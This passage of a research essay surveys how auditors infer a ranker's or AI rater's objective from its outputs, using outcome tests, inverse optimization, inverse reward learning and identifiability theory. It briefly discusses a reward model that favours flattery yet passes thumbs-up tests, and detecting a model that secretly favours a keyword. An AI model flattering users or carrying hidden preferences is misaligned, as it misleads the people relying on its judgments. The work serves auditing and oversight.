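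Roth and colleagues also prove that these comparisons are the only test available to an auditor who sees only outcomes and group membership at each rank. If the data pass them all, an unbiased ranker using information hidden from the auditor could have produced the same data. A ranker that slightly penalises one group can therefore escape detection, because the story it ranks higher may still be better on average despite the penalty. This is less likely in longer lists, where neighbouring items tend to be closer in quality.

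An auditor who can see the ranker's scores can use a more direct test. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) used internal data from LinkedIn, where they worked, to examine older versions of two of its algorithms. One, InstaJob, notifies people about new jobs if its score for them is above a threshold. The score predicts whether they will apply and whether a recruiter will then respond. Among people with similar scores, including those just above the threshold, men had better outcomes than women, so the algorithm had underrated men relative to women. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that correcting this would have improved total outcomes by almost 1 per cent with the same number of notifications.

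The other algorithm, People You May Know, suggests new contacts. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the algorithm had underrated women. Roth and colleagues checked their method on InstaJob by turning its scores into ranked lists. When a woman was ranked just above a man, the man did better on average, so in this case an auditor with only the order and the outcomes would have reached the same conclusion as one with the scores.

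### When marginal cases mislead

Even perfect knowledge of the marginal cases may not show whether a rater applied one standard. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge weighs the risk that a defendant will commit a crime against the harms of detention, such as a lost job or a disrupted family, and may accept more risk from a defendant with children. The risk threshold then varies within each racial group, and the marginal defendants of two groups may face different thresholds even if the judge ignores race.

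A news ranker could have the same problem. Suppose it requires accuracy of 0.8 from outlets that are slow to report breaking news but only 0.7 from fast ones. Half the outlets on each side are fast.

| | Slow outlets (0.8 required) | Fast outlets (0.7 required) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Accuracy 0.6: rejected | Accuracy 0.7: just accepted |
| Right-leaning | Accuracy 0.8: just accepted | Accuracy 0.9: easily accepted |

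The marginal left-leaning outlets have an accuracy of 0.7 and the marginal right-leaning ones 0.8. An auditor would conclude that the ranker was stricter with the right, although the rule doesn't mention politics and speed is unrelated to politics. Canay and colleagues show that the test is valid if the threshold depends only on group membership and factors the auditor can observe and hold fixed. Google's news rankings weigh many factors besides authoritativeness, so they probably wouldn't meet that condition if accuracy were the only outcome.

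When the condition holds, a difference in outcomes at the margin shows that the thresholds differ, but not why. Canay and colleagues list several possible reasons besides prejudice: the decision-maker may predict one group's outcomes badly, have other aims, or care about something the recorded outcome misses. Errors in the outcome data can also look like bias. If fact-checkers examine right-leaning outlets more closely, they will catch more of those outlets' errors, and a ranker that treats both sides alike will seem lenient towards the right. An outcome test can therefore support a claim of unequal standards, but showing that the ranker has a misaligned objective requires other evidence.

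### Which outcome should count?

Suppose a ranker orders stories only by expected clicks. In third place, left- and right-leaning stories both get 5 clicks per 100 views, so an auditor who measures clicks concludes that the ranker applied one standard. Fact-checkers later find that 95 per cent of the right-leaning stories in third place were accurate, compared with 80 per cent of the left-leaning ones. An auditor who measures accuracy concludes that right-leaning stories had to be more accurate to reach the same position.

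Both auditors have measured correctly. But the first auditor chose clicks as the outcome and so treated reader demand as a legitimate signal. A ranker that successfully maximises clicks will always pass that test. Roth and colleagues explicitly include maximising engagement among the objectives their test counts as unbiased. A reward model that favours flattery could likewise pass a test based on users' thumbs-up clicks.

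Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that the LinkedIn test has the same limit, because it audits each algorithm against the objective it was given. If recruiters ignore well-qualified women, an algorithm that correctly predicts this will give those women low scores and still pass. Yu and Saint-Jacques separate the recruiters' bias from the algorithm's because correcting the scores would not make recruiters any fairer.

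Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, defines self-preferencing in terms of a chosen outcome. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above "similar" ones from other companies. Under Haupt's definition, ownership may affect a product's rank only through an accurate prediction of what consumers will do, such as click or buy. This prediction is a resolving variable in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense. Haupt would apply the same rule to AI shopping agents, which might otherwise steer users towards merchants connected with the agent's developer.

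Consumers' choices are a reasonable guide to which USB sticks are similar. Judging news stories the same way would treat a false story and an accurate one as similar if they attracted equal numbers of clicks.

### What outcome data can outsiders get?

Platforms record clicks and purchases, but outsiders usually have to use proxies. Reimers and Waldfogel had to infer Amazon's book sales from its bestseller ranks, which may not distinguish purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, a service that includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles. Spotify published streams only for each country's top 200 songs. Only 36 per cent of the songs in Reimers and Waldfogel's study reached that list, so they assigned the rest the lowest figure they could observe. Expedia released much better data for a competition in 2013, including 121,545 searches in which it showed hotels in random order. Researchers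 can use those searches to measure how much position itself affects bookings.

Reimers and Waldfogel say regulators could easily obtain the data they need. Haupt proposes that platforms randomise the ranking for perhaps 0.01 per cent of traffic and log the predictions, rankings and outcomes for auditors.

Outsiders can use fact-checks, published corrections or Community Notes to measure an outlet's accuracy without the platform's help, even if the ranker has demoted that outlet. A bank, by contrast, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor could therefore look for cases where the ranker demoted accurate right-leaning outlets while promoting less accurate left-leaning ones. Such cases would be evidence of unequal treatment, but the auditor would still have to rule out legitimate reasons for the ranking, such as freshness or relevance.

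## How much of a scoring rule can be recovered from rankings alone?

An outcome test depends on knowing how each story later turned out. An auditor who lacks that information may still know the order in which the ranker put the items and some of their attributes, such as an outlet's reliability and readership. Inverse optimization uses data like these to find the objectives that would make the observed decisions the best ones. It reverses ordinary optimization, which finds the best decision for a given objective. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review its uses, which include inferring travellers' preferences from their routes and doctors' aims from the treatments they choose.

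### From an order to a range of weights

The auditor begins by assuming a form for the rule. Suppose a news ranker weighs reliability against reader demand, both measured from 0 to 1:

score = w × reliability + (1 − w) × demand.

The auditor doesn't know the weight w, which is 1 if only reliability counts and 0 if only demand counts. The ranker puts three outlets in the order A, B, C.

| Outlet | Reliability | Demand | Score |
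|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6w |

Each observed pairwise ordering then becomes an inequality. A is above B, so 0.2 + 0.7w > 0.6, which means w > 0.571. B is above C, so 0.6 > 0.9 − 0.6w, which means w > 0.5. A is also above C, but that only requires w > 0.538, which the first inequality already guarantees. All three hold if w is between 0.571 and 1. Chan and colleagues call the values that fit the observed decisions perfectly the "inverse-feasible set". For a ranker, it is the set of weights compatible with its rankings.

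A range of weights can settle some questions. Every compatible value of w is above 0.5, so if the assumed form is right, the ranker gives more weight to reliability than to demand. But the order of the three outlets can't show whether w is 0.6 or 0.95.

### Choosing informative pairs

Another pair narrows the range only if its order varies across the compatible weights. If one outlet is both more reliable and more in demand than another, it comes first whatever w is, so the auditor learns nothing. Outlets D (reliability 0.8, demand 0.5) and E (0.7 on both) are more useful, because D comes first only if w is above 0.667. Seeing D first would leave the range from 0.667 to 1, and seeing E first would leave 0.571 to 0.667.

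An auditor who can submit invented items can test the midpoint of the range, 0.786. At that weight, an outlet with reliability 0.65 and demand 0.2 ties with one that has reliability 0.5 and demand 0.75, so either order eliminates half the range. The auditor then builds a new pair for the new midpoint. Ten such pairs narrow the range from 0.429 to 0.429 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.0004. This requires that the rule has the form the auditor assumed, that the ranker applies it consistently, and that the auditor knows exactly how the ranker measures both attributes.

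Real rankers weigh many attributes, and the more attributes there are, the more comparisons it takes to recover the scoring rule. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a learner can learn to match the choices of a decision-maker that scores options by a weighted sum of n attributes. In each of T rounds, the decision-maker picks the best of several options. The learner, which has seen all the earlier rounds, guesses the weights and picks the option that scores highest under them. The learner's "regret" is the total difference, over all rounds, between the true scores of the decision-maker's picks and those of its own. An auditor could take the learner's role by trying to predict the top story in each of T searches.

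An early method kept regret to the order of √T. Sakaue and colleagues' method keeps it to the order of n ln T. When T goes from 100 to 10,000, √T grows tenfold but ln T only doubles. Other researchers had already reached that rate by tracking the whole set of compatible weights and guessing near its centre, but this gets very slow as the inequalities accumulate. Sakaue and colleagues' method takes no longer in the last round than in the first. They also prove that every method has regret at least proportional to n in the worst case.

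Low regret shows that the learner predicts choices well, but its weights may still be wrong. Wrong weights add no regret if they lead to the same choices.

### Attributes that move together

Suppose the auditor scores political lean from 0 for the far left to 1 for the far right, and in the pool of outlets lean always equals 1 − reliability. One ranker rewards only reliability, so its score is R. Another punishes only right-wing lean, so its score is −L, which in this pool equals R − 1. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change the order, so the two rankers put every list in the same order. So does any mixture of them, because

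aR − bL = (a + b)R − b,

and this rises with R whenever a + b is positive. A million more rankings from the same pool would not help. A learner who had settled on the wrong ranker would never make a mistake and would have no regret.

The ranker that rewards reliability and the ranker that penalizes right lean disagree about a pair only if the more reliable outlet is also the more right-leaning one. This pool has no such pairs, so the auditor has to construct one, such as an outlet with reliability 0.9 and lean 0.8 and another with reliability 0.4 and lean 0.3. The ranker that rewards reliability puts the 0.9 outlet first, while the other ranker puts it second.

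Real correlations are weaker than this. A reliable right-leaning outlet such as the *Courier* is particularly valuable to an auditor because it doesn't fit the pattern. But if the pool has only a handful of outlets like it, the auditor's conclusion depends on them, and misjudging the reliability of one or two could reverse that conclusion.

### Formulas for an award and for product ratings

Very different weights can fit the same ranking, even when the attributes are not perfectly correlated. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Manolios and Riedewald, 2024) presents RankHow, a program that searches for simple weighted sums that reproduce a given ranking. One example is the NBA basketball league's Most Valuable Player award, for which each member of a panel of sportswriters and broadcasters names five players, who get 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points.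 RankHow found two formulas that each give the panel's exact top three out of all the players who received a vote.

| Statistic | Weight in one formula | Weight in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rebounds | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Assists | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Steals | 0 | 0.10 |
| Blocks | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The formula on the left gives no weight to points, which is implausible for a basketball award. RankHow found the one on the right after Chen and colleagues required a weight of at least 0.1 on points. The panel voted and had no formula, so a good fit is not evidence that a rule of the assumed form exists. Chen and colleagues also warn that a fitted function may not be the true explanation of a ranking.

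An auditor could use the same kind of constraint to test an accusation of bias, by fixing the weight on political lean at zero and checking whether any weights still fit the ranking. If some do, a ranker that ignores politics could have produced it. If none do, then either lean affected the order, something the auditor left out did, or the rule has a different form. In the pool where lean equals 1 − reliability, this test could never rule out a ranker that ignores politics, but the ranking would be equally compatible with one that ignores reliability.

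Chen and colleagues also show why ordinary linear regression suits this problem badly. Someone who has only ranks must treat them as equally spaced scores, but real scores are rarely equally spaced. In an example with five items, the formula 0.99 × (first attribute) + 0.01 × (second attribute) reproduces the order exactly, but regression swaps the items in third and fifth place. RankHow instead minimises the number of places by which items are out of position.

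Manufacturers have a commercial reason to work out the formulas behind product ratings. In a 2012 project partly funded by an alliance between MIT and the carmaker Ford, researchers tried to recover the formula of a major rating company. They had big advantages over most auditors, because the company had said publicly that its scores were weighted sums of a known list of factors, and they had about ten years of its ratings. But they had only 209 products in the category they were studying, with 19 factors to weigh, and they could see most of the factors only as rounded values, so they also used data from 212 products in another category.

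Their method searched for the weights that put as many pairs of products as possible in the right order, and it could count pairs near the top of the list more heavily. They fitted the weights on three-quarters of the products, predicted where the remaining quarter would rank, and repeated this until every product had been in the test group. No method was best in every round, but this one was the most consistent, especially at the top of the list. In one group of products, it ranked every product within three places of its true position. A version of regression put the second-best product eighth and the eighth-best third.

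These tests measured how well the formula predicted ranks. The researchers could not check whether their weights matched the company's, which were secret. A mismatch would matter to a manufacturer who acted on the formula, because two formulas that predict the ranks of existing cameras equally well may give different answers about whether a new camera would gain more from a better lens or a longer-lasting battery.

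### Noise, missing attributes and more complicated rules

Real rankings often fit no simple rule. Suppose the ranker in the first example puts E above D, which requires w to be below 0.667, but its order for another pair requires w to be above 0.786. No weight satisfies both, so the compatible set is empty. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, an earlier paper with the same main title, explain that this can happen because the observations are noisy or because the assumed model is simpler than the process that produced them. They propose choosing the weights under which the observed decision needs the smallest change to become optimal. They also provide a measure of fit between 0 and 1. Like R² in regression, it never falls when the model gains a variable, so a high value may only mean that the model has many variables.

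An auditor who can repeat a query can tell whether a surprising answer comes from noise or from a missing attribute. Noise makes the answer vary between repeats, while a missing attribute produces the same answer every time.

Another approach is to include noise in the model. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on human comparisons, makes the chance of one item beating another depend on the difference between their scores:

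P(D above E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (score of D − score of E))).

A ranker with a larger k is more consistent. If w is 0.8 and k is 10, the ranker puts A above C 97 per cent of the time but D above E only 60 per cent of the time. The most informative pairs in the halving procedure are close to a tie, so they are also the noisiest. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison of D and E about 65 times for the majority answer to have a 95 per cent chance of being right. Without repeats, a single wrong answer would make the auditor discard the half of the range that contains the true weight, and later comparisons could not correct the error.

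Methods that don't discard weights outright work better when the decision-maker sometimes chooses badly. Sakaue and colleagues prove a regret bound in which bad choices add a term that grows only with the square root of the total amount by which the choices fall short of the best ones.

An auditor who omits an attribute can infer the wrong scoring rule even if that rule fits every ranking. Suppose a ranker adds reliability (R) and speed of publication, and in the pool speed equals 1 − L, where L is political lean, so right-leaning outlets are slower. An auditor who recorded reliability and lean but not speed would find that R − L reproduces every ranking, and would report a penalty for right-leaning outlets that the ranker doesn't apply. This is omitted-variable bias again, and the perfect fit makes the false result more convincing.

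Weighted sums can describe more complicated rules if the auditor adds the right derived attributes, such as points per minute for basketball players, which Chen and colleagues suggest. To describe a news ranker that penalised right-leaning outlets only in political stories, the auditor would need an attribute equal to lean for political stories and zero for all others. An auditor who left out this attribute would find a smaller penalty spread over every subject, or might miss the penalty.

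Adding attributes also carries a risk, because a sufficiently flexible rule can fit any ranking. Chen and colleagues point out that a table listing the items in their observed order reproduces any ranking perfectly. Such a table explains nothing, so they look for the most accurate simple rule. Simple rules are easier to understand and to test on new items, but a ranker built on a large neural network may not follow one.

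### The objective of a language model

The same methods work on a language model's choices. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a language model repeatedly chooses between two simulated ways to run a hospital's emergency department, each described by two outcomes. A Bradley–Terry-style model fitted to the choices gives a coefficient for each outcome, and their ratio gives the outcomes' relative weight, as w does for the news ranker. Language models' choices also depend on which option comes first, so the fitted model includes a term for order. The study compares the fitted model's predictions with those of a benchmark that uses order alone.

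Unlike those options, a paragraph of text doesn't come with two numbers attached, so an auditor has to decide which attributes to measure. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's own embeddings as the attributes. Its method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of a system that pursues it.

They first trained small open models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, so they knew which objective they were trying to recover. For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's response as preferred. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and estimated a probability distribution over the weights, starting from a broad one and updating it with five batches of pairs.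 This distribution is a probabilistic version of the set of compatible weights, and a wide one means that many objectives could still explain the behaviour.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's response higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. When the models had been trained to be helpful instead, the figure was about 73 per cent for both sizes. Bou and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to produce broken fragments that avoided toxic words. With rewards from later batches, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as far as it had with the true reward.

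That is better evidence than the accuracy on pairs, because training pushes a model towards responses unlike those in the data, and a reward that only correlates with the true one is likely to fail on such responses. The narrowing of the distribution, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that ambiguity has fallen, is less convincing, because they treat the weights as independent to make the calculation manageable. In the pool where lean equals 1 − reliability, the data determine only the sum a + b, so a large a with a small b fits as well as the reverse. An approximation that treats a and b as independent cannot represent this trade-off, and would make both look almost settled.

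Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts to test whether their method would detect them. Uncertainty about the reward separated the prompts with keywords from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's output scored only 0.55 to 0.58. But this uncertainty also rose almost exactly in step with an input's distance from the training data. The method therefore seems good at flagging unusual inputs, but this doesn't show that it would detect a model that had learned to favour a particular keyword.

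The audit required more than black-box access because it used the models' embeddings and a version of each model from before the training under investigation. An outside auditor of a commercial rater would usually have neither. The auditor could take embeddings from an open model, but Bou and colleagues acknowledge that poor features can hide the structure of the task.

### Judging principles in words

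A regulator would learn little from a thousand weights on the numbers in an embedding. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to describe choices with a short list of principles in English. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgements and searches for a constitution that would reproduce them.

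A language model takes pairs of responses, each labelled with the annotator's preference, and proposes principles that might explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the pairs, and the program keeps those whose choices most often match the annotator's. The annotator can be a person or an AI rater, so an auditor could apply the method to any rater that compares texts on request.

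The method can find principles that a language model would not follow by default. Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. A language model agreed with 34 per cent of the reversed choices when given no special instructions, and with 61 per cent when given an inferred constitution. The method also found possible biases in unreversed data. A principle favouring overly long responses applied to almost every comparison in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of users' votes, and predicted 57 per cent of those votes correctly.

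Longer responses may also contain more useful information, and the voters may have been rewarding that rather than length. Findeis and colleagues say their principles correlate with the annotators' choices but may not be the reasons for them, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. They still think a principle such as favouring verbosity deserves investigation if it fits the data, whether or not anyone followed it on purpose.

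A list of principles also doesn't specify how to weigh one consideration against another, which even the simple news formula does. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity, the list doesn't determine which should win. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and chose a response, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures chose the same response only 73 per cent of the time.

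Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles to make them clearer and more widely applicable. The language model now reproduced 66 per cent of the original choices and the majority vote 65 per cent, but the two still disagreed in more than a fifth of comparisons, even though they used the same principles. The wording of the principles was also ambiguous. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for the same model asked twice. Clifford and colleagues conclude that an auditor should always report which model found the principles and which model applied them.

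In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to tie each stated reason more closely to the rater's behaviour. They studied raters that label prompts as harmful or harmless. One language model proposes reasons for and against each verdict, a separate technique estimates which words in the prompt influenced the verdict, and a check then removes any reason those words don't support. When one rater wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, the explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads, despite the cooking context. The method then merges many such explanations into general rules.

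The rules matched between 71 and 98 per cent of the verdicts of a judge called Granite Guardian, depending on the dataset. They matched 97 per cent of Llama Guard's verdicts on HarmBench, but only 57 per cent on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful would also match most of a competent judge's verdicts there. The OpenAI dataset mixes harmful and harmless text, so the 57 per cent figure is a better measure of how much of Llama Guard's behaviour the rules captured.

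## Can two raters with different objectives give identical ratings?

To recover a scoring rule from rankings, an auditor must know how the ranker measures each attribute. For reliability, the relevant measure is the rater's own estimate, which a black-box auditor can't see. A rating combines that estimate with the weight the rater gives to reliability and to everything else. Economists call the estimate a belief and the weights preferences, and these terms are useful for AI raters even if the rater has no mind. Raters with different beliefs and preferences can give the same rating.

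Suppose rater P estimates that the *Courier* gets 60 per cent of its stories right. P rates outlets only on accuracy, so it gives the *Courier* 0.60. Rater Q estimates that the *Courier* gets 90 per cent right but cuts the score by a third because of the outlet's politics, so its rating is also 0.60 (0.90 × ⅔). P's estimate may be wrong, but only Q has a misaligned objective.

Many other combinations give 0.60, such as a belief of 80 per cent with a cut of a quarter. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in hiring. The paper calls the set of beliefs and preferences that lead to the same treatment an "isodiscrimination curve". It proves that an employer who dislikes a group but believes its members are just as productive as others can treat them exactly as an employer does who has no dislike but believes they are less productive.

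Looking at more outlets may not help distinguish P from Q. If Q overestimates the accuracy of every right-leaning outlet by half, its one-third penalty cancels the error and its ratings match P's. This works only for ratings up to 0.67, because Q's estimate of an outlet's accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. A right-leaning outlet with a rating of 0.80 would rule out a uniform cut of a third, though not a smaller one.

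### Varying the evidence

An auditor can try to separate beliefs from values by giving the raters new evidence, which should change their beliefs but not a political penalty. For example, the auditor could show both raters 100 accurate stories from the *Courier*.

How far a belief moves depends on how firmly the rater holds it. A Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a common way to represent this. It acts like a record of a + b stories, of which a were accurate. The expected accuracy is a/(a + b), and after n more accurate stories it is (a + n)/(a + b + n). If P starts with Beta(6, 4), the 100 stories raise its rating to 106/110, or 0.96. If Q starts with Beta(9, 1), its belief rises to 109/110, but its rating after the cut is only 0.66.

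This small change isn't enough to expose Q, because a neutral rater that already had a firm opinion might also move this little. A rater that values only accuracy and starts with a Beta(336, 224) prior also gives the *Courier* 0.60. After 100 accurate stories its rating is 436/660, the same as Q's. This rater changes its rating slowly, but that isn't necessarily unreasonable, since it behaves as if it had already read 560 of the outlet's stories.

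| Accurate stories shown | P | Q | Stubborn neutral rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | just under 0.67 | 0.98 |

After 10,000 accurate stories, the stubborn rater reaches 0.98, because enough evidence eventually outweighs any Beta belief, but Q's rating can never pass two-thirds, however good the *Courier*'s record becomes.

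The ratings after 10 stories already differ slightly, so an auditor who trusted the Beta model could distinguish the two raters without a huge test. Similarly, Bohren and colleagues prove that in their hiring model, comparing decisions made with two different amounts of evidence identifies the employer's preferences, though not every detail of the employer's beliefs. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind. If the auditor added a press award instead of more stories, the rater might think awards are less informative about right-leaning outlets, which would introduce another difference in belief.

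Even the 10,000-story test works only if the rater treats the stories as a fair sample. Suppose P initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the auditor was showing it only accurate stories. After 10 accurate stories its rating would rise to 0.75, but after 100 it would fall back to 0.60. P expected the outlet to be right 60 per cent of the time, so 100 accurate stories in a row would make it almost certain that the auditor had selected them for accuracy, and P can learn nothing about the outlet from stories selected that way.

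Two people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will normally come to agree if they see the same endless evidence and know what it means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that a vanishingly small uncertainty about what the evidence means can be enough to leave them in lasting disagreement, though some forms of uncertainty don't have this effect. In one of the paper's examples, finding nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere suggests faulty instruments.

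The auditor could guard against this by repeating the test with a left-leaning outlet that also starts at 0.60. The rating would stall again if the rater distrusts the auditor, but would approach 1 if the rater is Q, which penalises only right-leaning outlets. But if the rater is more suspicious of samples from right-leaning outlets, the comparison again fails to separate its beliefs from its values.

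### What the theorems rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of the problem. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's errors and biases. An observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation still cannot work out the reward, because for any reward there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

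Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The agent may want nothing and follow a fixed rule, it may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what it does, or it may want the opposite and be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by its own standards. More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Neither ratings nor simplicity can therefore distinguish a rater that competently rewards accuracy from one that wants inaccuracy and always fails to get it.

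In their audit of language models, Bou and colleagues assumed that the trained model tends to prefer responses with higher rewards, with a fixed amount of noise. If they had allowed it to prefer lower rewards, the negative of every reward they found would have fitted equally well.

No auditor would take the anti-rational rater seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that ruling it out requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour that do not come from the observations. People share enough of these assumptions to interpret each other. The argument that a sensible explanation will be more complex than the absurd ones is less secure than the proofs, because it is a conjecture that rests largely on how intricate human biases are. The biases of a simple AI rater might be easier to describe. Common sense is less help in choosing between P and Q, because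 both are plausible.

Even when the planner is known, behaviour may not determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible after an unlimited amount of each kind of data. It finds that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a ranker puts D above E 60 per cent of the time and D above F 90 per cent of the time, the gap in score between D and F must be about five times the gap between D and E. A perfectly consistent ranker would reveal only the order. This method requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, and it recovers only scores. P and Q give the *Courier* the same score, so knowing that score exactly wouldn't distinguish them.

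### Assumptions that restore an answer

Several results show that an observer can recover a reward by watching an agent in more than one environment. Someone who sees an agent open a door can't tell whether it likes opening doors or wants what is behind them, but can find out by changing what is behind the door. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a few experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible.

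Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose choices are partly random. They recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors, which set how much future rewards count relative to present ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a set of environments is varied enough.

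For a news rater, changing the environment means changing the outlets and the evidence about them. The results on discount factors are less useful, because a rater that scores one text at a time has no future rewards to weigh. All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the observer doesn't know the agent's errors, observing it in more environments may not help.

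Another approach is to find out what the rater believes. Bohren and colleagues prove that a researcher who knows an employer's beliefs and decisions can work out the employer's preferences. They tested this by having participants act as employers and make wage offers to workers who had answered a set of questions. The employers saw each worker's nationality, gender and age, but not the worker's score.

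In a study by Bohren and colleagues, employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. The researchers asked the employers about their beliefs and found that they wrongly expected Americans to do much worse, which explained most of the gap. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they were prejudiced against Americans. After seeing the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction expected if they were correcting a mistake.

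An auditor could likewise ask a language model what share of the *Courier*'s stories are accurate. If the model answered 90 per cent but rated the outlet 0.60, that would suggest a penalty like Q's. But the answer is another output, and the model may not use the same estimate when it rates the outlet.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found a way to hold beliefs fixed without knowing most of them. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as how crime had changed under Obama, and had them answer with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which.

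Someone who thinks both directions equally likely learns nothing about the source from either message. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. An auditor could give a language model the same task, if the model's stated midpoint is its actual midpoint. The result also complicates the distinction between P and Q, because the participants' political preferences affected their beliefs. A rater might have no separate political penalty but discount good evidence about outlets on one side.

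Auditors can also compare raters that have the same evidence. Deb and Renou (2021) give an example with two employers who read the same applications and decide whom to interview. One invites a particular man and rejects a particular woman, while the other does the reverse. If both employers draw the same conclusions from the applications and want only productive workers, at least one must be using different standards for men and women. Otherwise the employer with the lower standard would invite everyone the other invites. An auditor can infer this without knowing how good the applicants are. But if the employers can have private information, any pattern of decisions is possible even if both want only productive workers. Two language models with different training data could easily form different beliefs about the same outlet.

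### Mistaken predictions and unusual preferences

An auditor may want to know whether a rater is judging accuracy badly or competently pursuing a different objective. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) sets out when the two can be told apart, using pretrial release decisions like those that Canay and colleagues considered. A judge who detains people who would have turned up in court may be predicting badly, be especially averse to the risk that defendants won't appear, or know something that isn't in the records.

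To show that the judge is predicting badly, a researcher needs two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction, meaning that some characteristics affect the decision only by affecting the prediction. For instance, a defendant's history of missing court dates might matter only as evidence of whether the defendant will miss another. Without this assumption, the judge could have a different standard for every kind of defendant. The second is a limit on what the detained defendants would have done if released, because otherwise the judge's private information could have been perfect.

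Suppose an auditor applies this to a news ranker and assumes that an outlet's age matters to the ranker only as evidence of accuracy. The ranker promotes new right-leaning outlets that make errors in 30 per cent of their stories and demotes old ones that make errors in at most 20 per cent. No standard for right-leaning outlets, however harsh, can explain this, because a ranker that predicted errors well would have promoted the old outlets first. If the auditor's assumption holds, the ranker's predictions are systematically wrong.

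New York City courts assign judges to defendants more or less at random, so Rambachan could put limits on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risk. Missing outcomes are less of a problem for news, since fact-checkers can examine demoted outlets too.

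The exclusion restriction is harder to justify. Rambachan suggests following established practice in the field, appealing to laws or social norms about what should not influence a decision, or reporting how the conclusion changes under different restrictions. Basing the restriction on a norm makes a failed test ambiguous. If the norm is that a ranker's objective should not depend directly on an outlet's age, a failure could mean either that the ranker predicts badly or that its objective does depend on age.

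A ranker can pass the test and still be politically biased. In the example, the auditor held political leaning fixed and allowed any standard for right-leaning outlets, so a ranker with accurate beliefs and a political penalty would pass.

### Does an auditor need to know the objective?

One reply is that an auditor should measure what a rater does and ignore what it is trying to do. The *Courier* loses the same number of readers whether P or Q produced its 0.60. In Skalse and colleagues' more precise version, ambiguity about a reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For a fixed rater and a fixed set of outlets, a list of ratings may be all anyone needs.

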